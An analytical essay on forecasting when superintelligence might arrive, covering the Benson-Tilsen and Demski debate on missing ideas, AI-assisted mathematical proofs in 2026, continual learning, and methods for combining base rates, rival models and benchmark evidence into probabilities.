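The AI could check its results in both the first case and the last, but it achieved far less in the last. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. So easy checking can't fully explain its success with software, which also depended on not needing new ideas. These are one researcher's estimates from a handful of projects in early 2026, and models have improved since. But the method is sound, because if the same system does a year's work on one task and a week's on another, the difference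 must come from the tasks.

The strongest evidence that a system has general ability would be that it performs well in fields its developers didn't train it on. This evidence is also the hardest to get, because outsiders seldom know what the training included. Greenblatt's impression is that judgement doesn't yet transfer well between fields. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is evidence that exploration and planning do transfer, at least between small worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody can write down the winning condition in advance.

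## The case that necessary ideas are still missing

Some sceptics think current AI can't do open-ended innovation. They accept that AI systems are improving quickly, including at difficult tasks, but expect progress to stop short of superintelligence because reaching it requires ideas that nobody has had yet. If they are right, extrapolating trends in AI capabilities can't predict when superintelligence will arrive, because those trends will flatten at an unknown level short of it.

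Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made this case most explicitly in a written debate with Abram Demski in July 2025. Demski wanted to see whether he could defend his short timelines, because his opinion tended to follow whoever he had spoken to last. He expected superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and in less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo.

### The argument premise by premise

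Benson-Tilsen numbered his premises and asked Demski which of them he rejected. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, meaning ideas about how a mind should learn and think.
2. Computers don't contain those ideas by default, just as piles of steel aren't bridges, so before looking at the evidence we should expect general intelligence to be a long way off.
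3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. A forecaster should therefore be very unsure when general intelligence will arrive, though what AI can already do should move her somewhat towards earlier dates.
5. Someone that unsure should spread her probability over a long period.

He bases premise 1 on evolution, which found the ideas behind the human mind through a very long search. A genetic change that slightly improves how a brain develops over 20 years can spread, because natural selection acts on the animal's whole life. Training a language model mostly rewards success at single tasks, which are far shorter and simpler than a life. He thinks human researchers have found few ideas of the kind evolution found, and none that are very impressive.

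Demski accepts premise 1 but expects the ideas to be easier to find. Evolution's long search is weak evidence that they are hard to find, because evolution also took a very long time to produce flight, and engineers who wanted to fly were much quicker.

He rejects the conclusion of premise 2 because the same reasoning would imply that bridges are far in the future. Steel doesn't turn into a bridge by itself, but people who want bridges build them, and AI companies are similarly trying to build general intelligence. This reply works only if the companies know roughly what to build, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3.

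Benson-Tilsen supported premise 3 with three observations about the systems of 2025. They did badly at truly new tasks, they needed far more examples than people do to learn the same thing, and a person with the same knowledge could have done much more with it. Demski agreed with all three but doubted that they were permanent features of the method. He also thought that being able to talk to a computer as one would to a person would be strong evidence that researchers have most of the ideas, if not for the possibility that conversation requires less general intelligence than people had supposed (the "missing update").

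The result of applying premise 5 depends on what the forecaster spreads her probability over, such as years or research effort. If something hasn't happened in *T* years of trying and she knows nothing else about it, a version of Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of *n* / (*T* + *n*) that it will happen in the next *n* years. AI research became a field in 1956, 70 years ago, so the chance for the next three years is 3/73, or about 4%. But far more people work on AI now than in 1956, with far better computers. If the next three years contain as much research effort as the whole history of the field so far, the same rule applied to effort gives 50%.

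Benson-Tilsen can reply that most of that effort doesn't count, because as far as he knows the large companies aren't looking for the missing ideas. A forecaster who agrees with him would count only the effort to find them, and her estimate could fall back towards 4%.

### Originated and copied ideas

Benson-Tilsen thinks AI's main deficiency is in how it acquires ideas. A mind originates an idea when it works the idea out for itself rather than copying it from somebody else. A student who reinvents a theorem without ever having seen it has originated it, even if it has been in textbooks for a century.

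He thinks children learn mostly by coming up with ideas themselves. A toddler forms the concept of a chair largely by herself and then learns what other people call it, whereas a language model gets the concept from what people have written. He thinks asking whether AGI is close amounts to asking whether AI can gain ideas the way the toddler does.

He doesn't think more human writing would teach a model to do this, because people seldom write down how they arrive at ideas. A mathematician publishes the finished proof and leaves out the false starts and the combinations she briefly considered and dropped. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, described how they thought, but even they could observe only a small part of their own thinking.

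Reinforcement learning has weakened this objection. A model trained on its own attempts, including false starts, learns from a record of discovery, though not a mathematician's. The objection still applies to work that nobody can score, because training then has no signal for which attempts to reinforce.

Demski thinks models already originate ideas a little. He mentions an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model already had the elements it needed and only learned to attach them to a new name, and that the important step is forming those elements. The experiment fits both views. A better test would use a function that nobody could describe without a concept missing from the training data, but such a concept is hard to find when the data include most of what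 people have written.

Demski also describes the disagreement using psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something new). He thinks language models have mostly crystallised intelligence and a little fluid intelligence, and he takes Benson-Tilsen to think they have no fluid intelligence. On Benson-Tilsen's view, Demski suggested, the models of 2027 might have more or less memorised every research paper and still be unable to write a new one. Demski himself expected them to do many of the things that make a bright doctoral student interesting.

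### How many ideas are missing

Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the large companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030, but considered the chance obviously above 0.1%. He objected to Demski's confidence, which he reported as about 50% by 2029 and later as 60% by 2030. He would also have disagreed with 15%, but would have found it much less strange. A forecaster can get to 15% simply by being unsure, but 60% requires positive reasons to think that researchers have the necessary ideas or will have them very soon.

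A simple model shows what such a forecaster has to believe. Suppose that important ideas arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that superintelligence follows as soon as researchers find the last missing one. The table gives the chance that they find all the missing ideas within three years.

| Ideas still missing | One every ten years | One every five years | One every two years | One a year |
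|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% | 78% | 95% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 44% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2% | 19% | 58% |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

Demski counts two major changes in how companies train language models, or about one every two years. They reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first reasoning models in September 2024. Benson-Tilsen has much rarer ideas in mind. He says most people never have one, lucky people have one, and an era-defining genius has several. He would probably choose the first column, or one further to the left.

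If AI doubled the rate of discovery, which is about the most that Benson-Tilsen expects from it, each of them would move one column to the right. With two ideas missing, the chance would triple from 4% to 12% for a sceptic who started in the first column, and rise from 44% to 80% for someone who started in the third.

The two men therefore differ largely because they count different things as ideas. Neither can list the missing ideas, so nobody can say which row of the table is right.

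### Whether better training methods are enough

Demski first argued that language models had progressed from writing like a schoolchild to writing like a graduate student in about six years, so it would be an odd coincidence if AI stopped improving at around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it wouldn't be a coincidence, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

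He then pointed out that the two changes in training had each raised the limit. A model that only predicts human writing can at best do what people can produce many examples of. The technique behind ChatGPT has people compare the model's answers, which raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, although in practice hurried raters keep it lower. Reasoning models train on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a computer can check some answers that no person could have found. Demski imagined later methods reaching the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know.

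The mathematics of 2026 has shown that he was right about the limit for checkable tasks. He had weaker grounds for expecting further changes to arrive on time. Both earlier changes applied reinforcement learning, which is decades old, to language models that companies already had. This could mean that old ideas are enough, or that the companies have not yet needed a new one.

An audience member at a live discussion between Benson-Tilsen and Demski raised a more general worry. Each time Benson-Tilsen named a weakness of language models, Demski could suggest a way around it, but after enough rounds Demski should expect the models to have other weaknesses that nobody has named yet. Demski replied that this reasoning is much more worrying for AI safety, where the first problem people miss could kill them, than for work on making AI more capable, where researchers can fail and try again as often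 as they like.

Unlimited attempts make eventual success likely, but not necessarily by 2029. Each unnamed weakness could take months or years to fix. Researchers also need to tell which failed attempts came closest, which is easy only if a test measures the ability they want. If Benson-Tilsen is right that benchmarks are bad at detecting whether a model originated an idea, a company's models could pass one benchmark after another without getting closer to that ability.

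Demski argued that uncreative AI could still set off an intelligence explosion by freeing researchers' time. Benson-Tilsen objected that more free time wouldn't produce many more deep ideas. Demski answered by questioning whether AI needs such rare ideas, since fields differ in how they advance. A programmer can often make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster through a series of small improvements. Demski supposed that an engineer might improve rocket engines several times in a career without being a genius. He expects small improvements to add up where people have not yet tried many of them, where related technology is also improving, and where it is easy to find out whether something works. He thinks AI research is such a field.

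METR's findings at Anthropic fit his description, but only for well-specified tasks, where small improvements are most likely to add up.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies, roughly, that prime numbers are spread as evenly as possible along the number line. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

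Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* raised this doubt before the certification and expected the checks to take weeks. Checks with two independent tools soon showed that Alpöge's statement matched the library's own version of the hypothesis, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general hypothesis, which the certificate does not cover.

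The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but it is less clear how much of it Claude originated. Alpöge started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogous result in an easier setting in 1969. Stepanov's proof used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many the proof needed. That suggests he had the main idea and Claude did the calculation, but he also credits Claude with the crucial steps, writes that it "far outpaced" him near the end, and admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

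The result bears on premise 3, that there is no strong evidence researchers have most of the ideas. It also tests Benson-Tilsen's prediction that language models would produce few interesting mathematical concepts of their own. Demski had expected that a model would eventually have to invent new abstractions to get better at proving theorems. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof, so nobody can yet say which prediction fits it better.

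They may find out fairly soon. The original proof was more than 17 million lines of code, but Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If mathematicians who study the shorter version find new concepts in it and use them in their own work, premise 3 will be much harder to defend. They may instead find that Claude was extraordinarily persistent in combining known techniques. Benson-Tilsen could then keep the premise, but he would have to accept that one of the most famous problems in mathematics required much less originality than almost everyone had thought. He would also need a reason to think that the ideas missing from AI are harder to find than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

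He could rightly say that a proof can be checked and has a clear goal, while nobody knows what the missing ideas would look like. But researchers can at least test a proposed learning method by training a model with it and seeing how well the model learns.

Other results from 2026 raise the same question about originality. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate* (Shapira, 2026) links to an explanation whose headline says the breakthrough "played to AI's strengths". Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic has proved that VP does not equal VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the unproven conjecture that P does not equal NP.

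OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations was for a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Hindustan Times, on the day OpenAI announced it, Alpöge and a co-author, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, released their own papers on how such a force can make some fluid equations break down. The timing suggests that the problem was ready to be solved, and therefore needed a smaller advance than its reputation implied. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's agents copied anything, and by Benson-Tilsen's definition, an AI still originates an idea if it finds it independently while people are finding it too.

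There is less evidence from outside mathematics, and it is less impressive. METR's staff found no use for the tests of AI that leading models designed in November, and Greenblatt's AI systems achieved little in early 2026 on projects that needed new ideas. Both observations support premise 3. On the other side, Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked Google's Gemini Neon to test how well various models write detective fiction. She found that it focused on the right features of its results and sometimes suggested further work she hadn't thought of. This is one user's impression of a small experiment, but it concerns the ability to see what is worth trying next, which mathematical proofs don't measure well.

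### AI that doesn't learn on the job

A more specific sceptical argument is that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. Engineers normally stop changing a model's parameters when its training ends. The model can use the text in its current session, but afterwards it keeps only the notes that it or its user saved. A new employee may know less than the model on her first day but be much more useful after six months, because she remembers what went wrong and why.

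Models also need far more data than people do. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new paradigms to fix this. In mathematics and programming, a company can have AI invent problems, keep the answers that a computer confirms, and train the next model on them. Such data is harder to generate for most other work, so a model that needs many examples depends on human data that may not exist.

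Demski doubts that the need for so much data is built into the method. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, researchers train language models on about as much language as a person encounters while growing up. They have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by making some changes to the design and training repeatedly on the same text. Benson-Tilsen asked what this was supposed to prove, since GPT-2 was far worse than current models. Demski answered that he had once expected even GPT-2's level to be impossible with so little text, and that the teams had small budgets. The result is evidence against the view that such networks can't learn efficiently at all, but nobody has shown that a larger budget would close the rest of the gap.

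Patel (2026) has made the continual-learning objection himself, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said in November that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still thinks it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all office work.

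His reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has become very good at. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes him as saying that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that one recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also thinks AI research contains many easy gains that a persistent enough worker could find. In his conversation with Erdil, Kokotajlo predicts that weaknesses such as the need for large amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has fully automated AI research and progress has accelerated.

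This is the best reply to the continual-learning objection, because it accepts that an idea is missing and proposes a way to find it. It would fail if AI needed continual learning to automate the research. A research programme lasts for months, and the people working on it develop a sense of which approaches are failing, much of which they never write down. Anthropic has sped up without AI that learns this way, which supports Patel's case. But its models mostly assist people, who remember the earlier work, so the speedup doesn't show that AI could run the research without them.

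### Why Erdil gives an intelligence explosion about 20%

In the conversation with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil says they differ mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity", meaning the feedback loop on a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real data. To count, the improvement has to continue through many factors of ten before it stops, and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence isn't good enough to justify a high probability, so he gives it 10–20% over three years.

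A forecaster can reach such a number even if she finds each step plausible. Suppose, with invented figures, that she gives a 60% chance that AI automates AI research in time, a 60% chance that progress then speeds up on the same computers, and a 50% chance that it keeps speeding up for long enough. The chance of all three is 18%.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas provide some evidence for doubting that progress would keep speeding up. According to Noahpinion, they found that although AI progress has accelerated, each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of self-improving AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a few deep ideas are missing, but even if none are, growing difficulty in finding the ordinary ideas that drive progress would slow the self-improvement loop.

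Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, and he gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If such an explosion would quickly lead to full automation, and nothing else would bring it about that early, then the other 80% of cases must supply 30 percentage points for the total to reach 50% by the end of 2040. So if no explosion comes before 2029, he should give full automation only about a 38% chance by the end of 2040. This makes him much more doubtful about the 2030s than his median suggests, with a yearly hazard of about 4%, compared with about 10% until the end of 2028.

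When he worked at Epoch AI, he thought AI would take 30 to 35 years or more to produce substantial economic growth, much longer than he now expects, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. His main reason was that the basic ability to act in the world is much harder to build than specialised skill. An earlier interview with Patel has a chapter headed "Even reasoning models lack animal intelligence".

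Erdil's predictions for 2027 suggest that he now expects this obstacle to shrink quickly. Patel reports Erdil's expectation that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop with a vast range of games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. Neither would show that AI can originate ideas, since a game has a winning condition and folded laundry is easy to recognise. But some games take a hundred hours or more and reward players for what they learned in the first ten. If AI beat those too, the lack of continual learning would look like a much smaller obstacle, while beating only the short ones would strengthen the objection.

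## How to combine the evidence into a probability

Erdil and Kokotajlo know the same trends and the same arguments about feedback and missing ideas, yet Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Kokotajlo gives over 50%. A forecaster can look for the source of such a gap by writing down her starting probability, how much she trusts each account of AI progress, and how much each piece of evidence changes her estimate. She can then check whether she believes the assumptions her estimate depends on.

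### A starting probability

Tom Davidson built the toy model of the feedback loop that the AI Futures Project used in November. He had earlier worked out a starting probability for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research became a field. Each year she learns how much research people have done, how much computing power they have used, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI can do. He asks how likely she should think it is, at the end of 2020, that someone will build AGI by the end of 2036.

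Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success in the year after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 failures, the chance is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the next 16 years.

But before any failures the same rule gives 1 in 2. The founders of the field would have had to expect AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, so Davidson sets the chance for the first year much lower, at 1/*N*. His preferred version of the rule is then

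chance of success next year = 1 / (*N* + *n*)

He chooses an *N* of 300 but considers anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. He bases this on rough comparisons, all of which he considers fairly weak. He lists 11 major achievements of other sciences, which took a median of 75 years, and cites a finding that a notable mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year.

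With an *N* of 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. The chance is higher if a trial is defined as a fixed percentage increase in research or computing power, because both were growing quickly, so a few years would include many trials.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total research effort so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
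| A 1% rise in the most computing power used to develop one system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gives each definition a weight of 30%, assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrives at about 8%. Other inputs that he finds plausible give results from 1% to 18%.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) reports that the semi-informative priors model gives about a 6% chance of AGI before 2030. Most of that period has passed, and if the 6% is spread evenly over the nine years from 2021 to 2029, about 2% falls in the last three. Superintelligence is harder to build than AGI, so 2% is, if anything, a high starting point for superintelligence by the end of 2029.

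This estimate is low mainly because Davidson started by assuming that AGI might take centuries. The long record of failure lowers it only a little. With an *N* of 300, 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The fact that people have been predicting thinking machines since the 1950s is therefore a weak argument for scepticism, unless there is also a reason to think the problem was always that hard.

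### Objections to the base rate

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, calls the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. Davidson can partly answer this. An *N* of 300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within the first 100 years of research, and people can judge whether that chance is sensible even if they reject the idea of trials.

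A more serious objection is that the method ignores how close AI already is. Davidson acknowledges this, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term figures too high, because AI could not run a company or conduct scientific research and he didn't expect it to learn to do so within a few years. Much of the evidence since then is a reason to raise the figures instead. His 8% doesn't account for AI's progress since the report, so quoting it as a forecast for today is misleading.

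The starting probability determines how strong the evidence must be to justify a given estimate. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. To get from there to 20%, a forecaster needs evidence about 12 times as probable if superintelligence arrives by the end of 2029 as if it doesn't. To get to 50%, she needs evidence 49 times as probable. So if two forecasters both start at 2%, the one who ends at 50% thinks the evidence is four times as strong as the one who ends at 20% does.

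Forecasters may have started from different probabilities. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 takes a forecaster from 2% to 50%, but from 0.5% only to 20%. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures for the first trial by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Two people could therefore agree about every development of the past five years and still give probabilities as far apart as Erdil's and Kokotajlo's.

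### Averaging over rival models

Starting from a base rate and multiplying by likelihood ratios is hard in practice because the evidence is so varied. Many forecasters find it easier to estimate the probability under each account of AI progress, then average the estimates, weighting each by how much they believe the account.

Suppose a feedback model, in which AI research accelerates itself, gives superintelligence a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a plain extrapolation of trends gives 25%, and a model in which necessary ideas are missing gives 3%. These figures are invented, as are the two forecasters' weights in the table.

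| Model | Chance by end of 2028 | Anna's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 75% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Plain trend | 25% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Missing ideas | 3% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted average** | | **38%** | **58%** |

Anna's calculation is 0.4 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% + 0.3 × 3%. She considers the feedback model more likely than either of the others, but she also thinks it is probably wrong, so reporting its 75% would be a mistake.

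Anna and Ben agree about what each model implies, so their 20-point gap comes entirely from the weights. Doubling the chance under missing ideas from 3% to 6% would raise Anna's forecast by less than a point, while moving a tenth of her weight from missing ideas to feedback would raise it by seven. So she would learn more by investigating whether AI research can accelerate itself than by refining any one model's date.

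No list of models is complete, so a forecast should leave some probability that all of them are wrong. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2045, which leaves 25% for later dates. He attributes part of that 25% to a remaining worry that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and part to respect for intelligent people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology.

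Ord recommends averaging over people as well as models. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that anyone making a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see the matter more clearly, although they do about half the time. He suggests that simply mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra would be a reasonable approach. In March 2026, his own median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to 100 years away.

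The weights also have to change as events occur. Davidson illustrates this with a red button whose behavior depends on a coin God has tossed. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, a 1% chance. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press makes no sound, the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%.

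Someone who never changes the weights contradicts himself. Suppose Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that a button is dead, and that otherwise each press has a 50% chance of making a sound. If he ignores what he hears, he gives every press a 25% chance, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be more than 50%.

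If 2028 ends without superintelligence, Anna should cut her weight on the feedback model from 0.4 to 0.16 and raise her weight on missing ideas from 0.3 to 0.47. Ben should cut his weight on the feedback model from 0.7 to 0.41. He would still believe that model more than any other, so he could honestly still expect superintelligence soon, but with much less confidence.

### What very high and very low numbers demand

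In February 2025 Dario Amodei predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Suppose "almost certainly" means 90%, that his favourite model gives 95%, and that everything else he finds credible averages 10%. If *w* is the weight on the favourite model, then

*w* × 95% + (1 − *w*) × 10% = 90%

and *w* comes to 94%. Making the favourite model more confident hardly helps, because even if it gave 100%, he would need to be 89% sure that it was right.

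It is hard to justify 94% confidence in a feedback model, because nobody has measured whether AI research can accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips. Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his view, and says it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". A forecaster needs less confidence in her favourite model if she can show that the rival models also point to early dates. If the rivals averaged 60% instead of 10%, she would need 86%. Rival models give superintelligence a higher probability by 2045 than by 2030, so a 90% forecast is much easier to defend for 2045.

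Very low forecasts also require a lot of confidence. Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence a 3% chance by the end of 2028, and his missing-ideas model gives 1%. Even if he gives the plain trend no weight, he can give the feedback model a weight of at most 2.7%. If he thinks the feedback model has a 10% chance of being right, his forecast should be over 8%. A 3% forecast therefore requires about as much confidence that the feedback model is wrong as a 90% forecast requires that it is right.

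### Ten benchmarks or one

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of many pieces of evidence can quickly produce near-certainty. Suppose a forecaster who gives superintelligence within a few years a 20% probability sees ten benchmarks rise, and each rise is twice as probable if superintelligence is near. Her probability rises to 99.6% if the ten are independent, because the combined ratio is 1,024, but only to 33% if all ten rose for the same reason, because the ratio is then just 2.

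Most real cases lie in between. Each benchmark score depends partly on what the forecaster wants to know about and partly on other things, such as how many similar questions the developer trained the model on. Call the second part the error. If the errors of any two measures have a correlation of *ρ* (zero for unrelated, one for identical), a standard result in statistics says that *k* equally good measures are worth

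*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | What ten measures are worth | Probability after all ten rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

If the correlation between benchmarks were 0.5, a hundred of them would provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. The correlation is probably high, because most benchmarks consist of the short, checkable tasks on which AI companies train their models.

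A forecaster who has benchmark scores learns more from one measure with different faults than from ten more benchmarks. Revenue can mislead because customers may pay for tools that don't replace any workers, but a company can't raise it by training on test questions. METR's interviews at Anthropic have other weaknesses. When revenue and the interviews both agree with the benchmarks, their agreement is some evidence, but it would be stronger if the interviews and much of the revenue came from different companies.

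People also tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. Someone who follows AI news every day receives mostly weak signals. If she overreacts to each one and also treats them as independent, both mistakes make her probability too high whenever most of the news is about AI progress.

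### Chains of steps and alternative routes

An argument for superintelligence by a given date often depends on several claims all being true. Davidson tried a version of his model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, and applied Laplace's rule to each one, counting 64 years of failure. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement is missing, 4% if two are missing and 0.8% if three are missing.

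The calculation assumes that the achievements are independent, which makes early AGI look almost impossible if the list of obstacles is long enough. Davidson points out how strong that assumption is. Even if researchers had already achieved 997 of 1,000 requirements, the calculation would ignore those successes and still give a 0.8% chance of achieving all of the other three.

A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of several steps should give each step the probability it would have if the earlier steps had already succeeded. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that AI automates AI research by the middle of 2028. Considering the later steps on their own, she also gives 60% to progress then accelerating and 60% to the acceleration lasting long enough to produce superintelligence by the end of 2029. Multiplying these gives 22%. But if AI did automate the research that early, she would have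 learned that AI was more capable than she had expected, and she might raise the later steps to 75% and 80%. The product is then 36%.

A critic can also make any prediction look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. Five steps at 80% each multiply to only 33%, yet 80% sounds generous to someone who considers each step separately.

A chain gives the probability of only one route to superintelligence, so the forecaster has to add the probability of the others. MIRI argues that if scaling up present methods stopped working, AI companies would put more of their money and researchers into finding other algorithms. Its senior researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky guesses that superintelligence needs between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. If the forecaster gives the first route a 36% chance, and thinks there is a 15% chance that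 another route would work if the first failed, her total is 36% + 64% × 15%, or about 46%.

The 15% must also depend on why the first route failed. If a chip shortage or a war over Taiwan stopped progress, it would probably block most other routes too. If that lowers the 15% to 5%, the total is 39%. Forecasters tend to think about either the alternative routes or the obstacles those routes share, and forget the other.

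### What a forecaster's revisions reveal

A rational forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower her probability on average. If she is at 40% today and expects next month's news to move her to 45% on average, she already has a reason to be at 45%.

Rises and falls don't have to be equally likely. Suppose there is a 75% chance that next month's news raises her estimate from 40% to 50%. In the other 25% of cases, the news must lower it to 10%, because 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%. Forecasts with a deadline usually show the opposite pattern. The chance that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2029 should fall slightly in most months, because it hasn't arrived and less time is left, while rare, dramatic news would raise it a lot.

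There is also a limit on how much a rational person should change her mind in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares:

movement = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + …

If the forecaster eventually finds out the answer, her average total movement has to equal the uncertainty she started with:

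average movement = *p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀)

Their example is the probability that two coin tosses both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, so the movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 25% × 75%.

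A rational person's squared changes in probability add up, on average, to at most 0.25, the value for someone who starts at 50%. One person can exceed that through bad luck, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate in a 2019 working version of the paper that a rational person who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total above 2.69. Reaching that total would take about 67 moves of 20 percentage points each, back and forth.

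They also tested more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, these people's forecasts moved about 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and those whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others.

In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his dates later, and in 2026 he moved them earlier, which some people might take as a sign that he was following the mood. The limit doesn't apply directly to dates, because a date has no fixed range. Someone who thinks superintelligence might arrive in 2028 or in 2300 can rationally move her expected date by decades. Kokotajlo's forecasts have to be turned into probabilities for one deadline before the limit can be applied to them.

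In April 2025 his median for TED-AI was 2028, so he gave it roughly a 50% chance by the end of that year. In early 2026 he gave it 28% by January 2029. By November he gave over 50% to a nearly identical event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. His probability moved by about 22 points each time, for a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of 0.10.

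Since he is back at about 50%, he should expect another 0.25 on average before the question is settled. That would bring the total to 0.35, which is 40% more than the average for someone who started at 50% but far below 2.69. The true total is less than 0.35 because he moved in several steps each way, and two moves of 11 points count half as much as one of 22. So his reversal is not good evidence of irrationality, and one forecaster's record on one question could hardly provide such evidence.

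A long run of revisions in the same direction may be a worse sign. Ord describes how, in five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. If forecasters could have predicted each year that their forecasts would move earlier again, they should have moved them at once. But the revisions may also have come from one big surprise, the success of language models, which unfolded over several years.

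### How far to defer to insiders

The rule about known directions partly supports Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the November revisions should have come months earlier, when the companies were already reporting a speed-up. Suppose a forecaster was at 30% in October, thought there was a 70% chance that METR would confirm the companies' claims, and moved to 45% when it did. Her October estimate should have been at least 0.7 × 45% = 31.5%, even if a negative report would have taken her to zero. But a forecaster who gave confirmation only a 30% chance could consistently move from 30% to 45% if a negative report would have taken him to about 24%.

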